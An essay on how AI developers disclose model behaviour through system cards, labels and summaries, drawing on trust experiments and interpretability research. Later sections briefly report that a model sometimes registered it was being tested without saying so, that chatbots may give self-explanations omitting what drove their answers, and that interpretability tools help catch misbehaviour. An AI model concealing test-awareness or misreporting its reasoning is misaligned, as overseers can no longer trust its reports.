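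Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles are the standard example of a simple public label, but they are weak evidence that such labels make people safer. Since 1998, restaurants have displayed an A, B or C in the window, where people see it just before deciding whether to eat there. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose and that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20 percent. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the hospital data and found that admissions also fell in neighbouring counties that had changed nothing, because a large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before the grades came in. The grades may still have affected where people ate.

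American mortgage data are a better model for AI disclosure, because they reached the public through journalists. Since the 1970s, federal law has required banks to report where they lend, but very few borrowers ever read the data. The records were useless to most Atlanta residents until 1988, when *The Atlanta Journal-Constitution* used them in a map and a story showing that banks were lending far less in Black neighbourhoods than in white ones with similar incomes. The city's banks soon promised new loans.

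System cards already have intermediaries of this kind. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through OpenAI's card for people who won't read it, skipping results that look as expected. Mowshowitz also disputes some of the companies' judgments, such as Anthropic's decision that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but assumes that readers have a good deal of technical knowledge. A developer that wants newspapers to explain and question its results in the same way should publish them as a downloadable table and keep the test names the same from one model to the next.

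### How people respond to AI labels and explanations

A company can lose trust by being honest about its use of AI. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people judged professors, managers, designers, investment funds and others who had used AI in their work. Participants consistently trusted those who disclosed their AI use less than those who kept quiet, even when disclosure was compulsory. Trust was lower still when someone else exposed the AI use. These results give a company a selfish reason to disclose only if it expects to be found out.

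Labels can also lower trust in true information. Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to 4,976 people in Britain and the United States. Participants rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. Many assumed the label meant that AI had written the whole article without supervision. Altay and Gilardi conclude that labels need to make their meaning clear.

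Other labels, such as certificates showing that an AI system has been audited, reassure people. Scharowski and colleagues (2023) studied these certificates through 12 interviews and a representative survey of 302 people. They found that certificates increased people's trust and their willingness to use the system, especially for high-stakes decisions. In the interviews, certificates eased worries about data protection more than worries about how well the system worked. But a certificate doesn't show how thorough the audit was, so a careless audit could reassure people just as much.

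In a Munich experiment, Eiband and colleagues (2019) gave 30 people an app that recommended meals. One group saw real reasons for the recommendations, another saw sentences that only looked like reasons, and the rest saw no explanation. The empty explanations produced trust similar to the real ones. Thirty people are too few to settle the matter, but the result suggests that companies may be misled if they judge their explanations by whether customers like them.

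Accurate detail can mislead people too. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices in New York with the help of a simple statistical model. Participants who could see exactly how the model calculated each price were better at predicting its estimates but worse at noticing when it was badly wrong, apparently because they had too much to take in.

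None of these experiments used a system card or a summary of training content, but their results suggest how a developer should test a public text. Asking readers whether they trust the model more is a poor test, since even an explanation that contains no information can increase trust. Alder's developer could give half its test readers the true text and the other half a version that falsely states that Alder misreads half of all dates. If both groups are equally willing to rely on Alder, the text isn't informing them.

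### Rewriting a passage from a system card

Anthropic's November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes a test of biological and chemical risk. Teams used the model on two research problems, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths, and graders marked their reports. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of the card's passage on the test.

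| What Anthropic wrote | What a general reader needs |
|---|---|
| "no report to date has scored higher than 3 out of 10 on feasibility" | None of the plans looked likely to work |
| Reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, "up from 8.4 working days for Opus 5.5" | The AI saves about three weeks of work, nearly twice as much as an earlier model did |
| 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, by their own account | Most users thought they needed it |
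| "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" | It is bad at telling new ideas from old ones |

The passage starts with scores, and a reader has to know already why they matter. Anthropic explains the threshold in its September card for the previous version, *System Card: Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). It is the point at which a model could stand in for the rare experts whose absence makes new weapons hard to develop. A version for general readers could begin there:

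> We don't think this AI could replace the rare experts that someone would need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. We asked teams to use it for difficult research, and graders marked their reports. The graders estimated that the work would have taken about three weeks without the AI, compared with less than two weeks for work done with an earlier model. But they gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for how practical its plan was. The AI was good at finding and analysing existing research, but it often mistook a small change to an old idea for a new one.

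The short version gives the purpose and the answer first, and a reader can see that a model may speed up research a great deal without producing a plan that works. But a specialist can no longer tell what the teams worked on, how many people took part or how they rated the model's help. The short version also omits the teams' trouble with the software, which may have lowered the scores. It should therefore link to the full passage.

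Plain wording also makes it easier to notice when a report doesn't say what score would have been alarming. Most readers will want to know, and Mowshowitz, who agrees with Anthropic's conclusion, complains that the company doesn't make this clear. Anthropic could supply the number, which an editor can't do. Without it, "3 out of 10" sounds like a failed exam, although someone planning an attack may need only one plan that works.

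### Which format for which reader

| Format | Whom it serves | What Alder's developer could put in it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short label | Someone about to use the product | "Check dates taken from scanned documents" | No room for evidence |
| Layered notice | A user with one question, such as whether the company trains on chats | Short answers, each linked to a longer one | Many readers stop at the short answer |
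| Plain-language summary | Journalists, teachers, job applicants | Two or three pages on uses, tests, weaknesses and data | The company chooses what to leave out |
| Full report | Researchers, evaluators, lawyers, business customers | Methods and results for every test | Few other people will finish it |

Layered notices are popular with companies because they seem to offer both brevity and detail. In *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*, McDonald and colleagues (2009) tested layered notices and other privacy policy formats with 749 internet users. People answered questions faster with a layered notice than with an ordinary policy, but less accurately. They did better on the harder questions with a standardised report in short bullet points. No format let people reliably understand the companies' practices.

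The top layer therefore has to contain whatever would most surprise the reader. In OpenAI's EU summary for GPT-5.5, for example, "We may train on your ChatGPT conversations unless you opt out" would be a better first answer to the question about user data than "no".

A developer should write the full report first and base the shorter texts on it, so that every sentence in a label or summary has supporting detail in the report. It should also put the model's version and the date on each document.

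### How public texts go wrong

Length is the most obvious problem. *Overview: Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, an unofficial online guide, lists one of Anthropic's 2026 system cards at 244 pages. At two minutes a page, it would take more than eight hours to read. Researchers need much of this detail, and a company may want it on record in case something goes wrong, so shortening the full report would be the wrong solution.

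The order of the material is easier to fix. The assessment of the most dangerous abilities begins on page 71 of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), after sections on subjects such as health advice and factual errors. In OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), it comes near the front, after the overview and short sections on training and internal use. That card also has a change log, which helps people who read the previous one.

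Even a well-ordered document is hard to use if its headings mean nothing to the reader. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a parent can easily find "Safe Completions for Users Under 18", and "Avoiding Deceptive Interactions with Users" is just as clear. But few general readers could guess what "Respecting Auto-Review" and "Blocker Deception" cover. Readers also have to find the document first, and the Dublin audit showed that training summaries can be hard to find.

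Vague words about risk cause a different kind of confusion. In its September card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", saying that recent incidents had made it less certain. A general reader can't tell whether "low" means one chance in a hundred or one in a million. Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested how people in 24 countries understood similar terms from the UN climate panel's reports. People took phrases such as "very likely" to be much closer to fifty-fifty than the panel intended, and understood them better when the numbers were given alongside.

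Evidence suggests that admitting uncertainty about a figure reduces trust only slightly, though companies may fear a larger loss. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Trust fell mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range. If Anthropic has no defensible number for catastrophic risk, it could describe the kind of event it has in mind and what evidence would make it change the rating again.

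Hedging can also make a sentence too vague to be wrong. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, states that GPT-5.2, "like OpenAI's other models", was trained on "diverse datasets". A reader learns nothing from this about GPT-5.2 in particular.

Launch pages are promotional, which is harmless when readers recognise it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with two solved problems in black hole physics and a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and discusses safety near the end. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* discusses safety just before the prices. Many customers will read nothing else, so each page should state the model's most important known weakness near the top, even though nobody should expect a risk assessment there.

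True statements can also be promotional. According to the unofficial guide, Claude Mythos Preview was Anthropic's best-aligned model, meaning it behaved most as its developer intended, but it also posed the greatest risk from misbehaviour. Both can be true because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it goes wrong. A company that reported only the first finding would mislead its readers.

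### What developers can't explain themselves

Clearer writing can't make up for gaps in what developers themselves understand. They know how they trained a model and can measure what it does, but they can't yet fully explain how it arrives at an answer. Anthropic's research page, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, says of these models that "nobody really knows how they work internally."

The company's interpretability team used to aim for a complete account of what happens inside models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced on 3 December that the team now concentrates on work that can help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that the company increasingly needs such research to catch and investigate misbehaviour by its current models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's team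 had made a year earlier.

Anthropic has had more success at translating a model's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that starts with the long list of numbers representing a model's internal state at one moment. One copy of the model turns these numbers into a written description, and another copy tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the recovered numbers closely match the originals.

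This method helped Anthropic discover that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes registered that it was being tested without saying so. But training rewards descriptions that are useful to the second copy, whether or not they explain the model faithfully to people, so the researchers checked their main findings with other methods. Lindsey reports that such tools already support Anthropic's monitoring but aren't reliable enough to be the main defence.

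An explanation can also be convincing but meaningless. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that seemed to respond to human emotions. They had run so many statistical comparisons that some were bound to show a response by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several popular methods for explaining AI models have the same weakness and produce plausible explanations even for untrained networks of random numbers.

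In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the research company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that people can now understand most individual neurons in even the largest models. In one image-recognition network, ordinary improvements to the design made nearly all the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the general claim a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, knowing what each neuron responds to does not by itself explain why a model ranked one job applicant above another.

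Users can't rely on a chatbot to explain its own reasoning fully. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. A user who asks why it gave an answer may get a sensible explanation that leaves out what determined that answer.

Developers should describe what a model does and how they found out, and admit when they don't know the cause. "Alder understands CVs but sometimes gets confused by dates" makes the model sound like a careless human reader and wrongly implies that the developer knows why the errors happen. "In our tests, Alder got about one date in five wrong on scanned CVs, and we don't know why" is more useful to an employer, because it gives them a reason to check the dates on every scan instead of only the messy ones.
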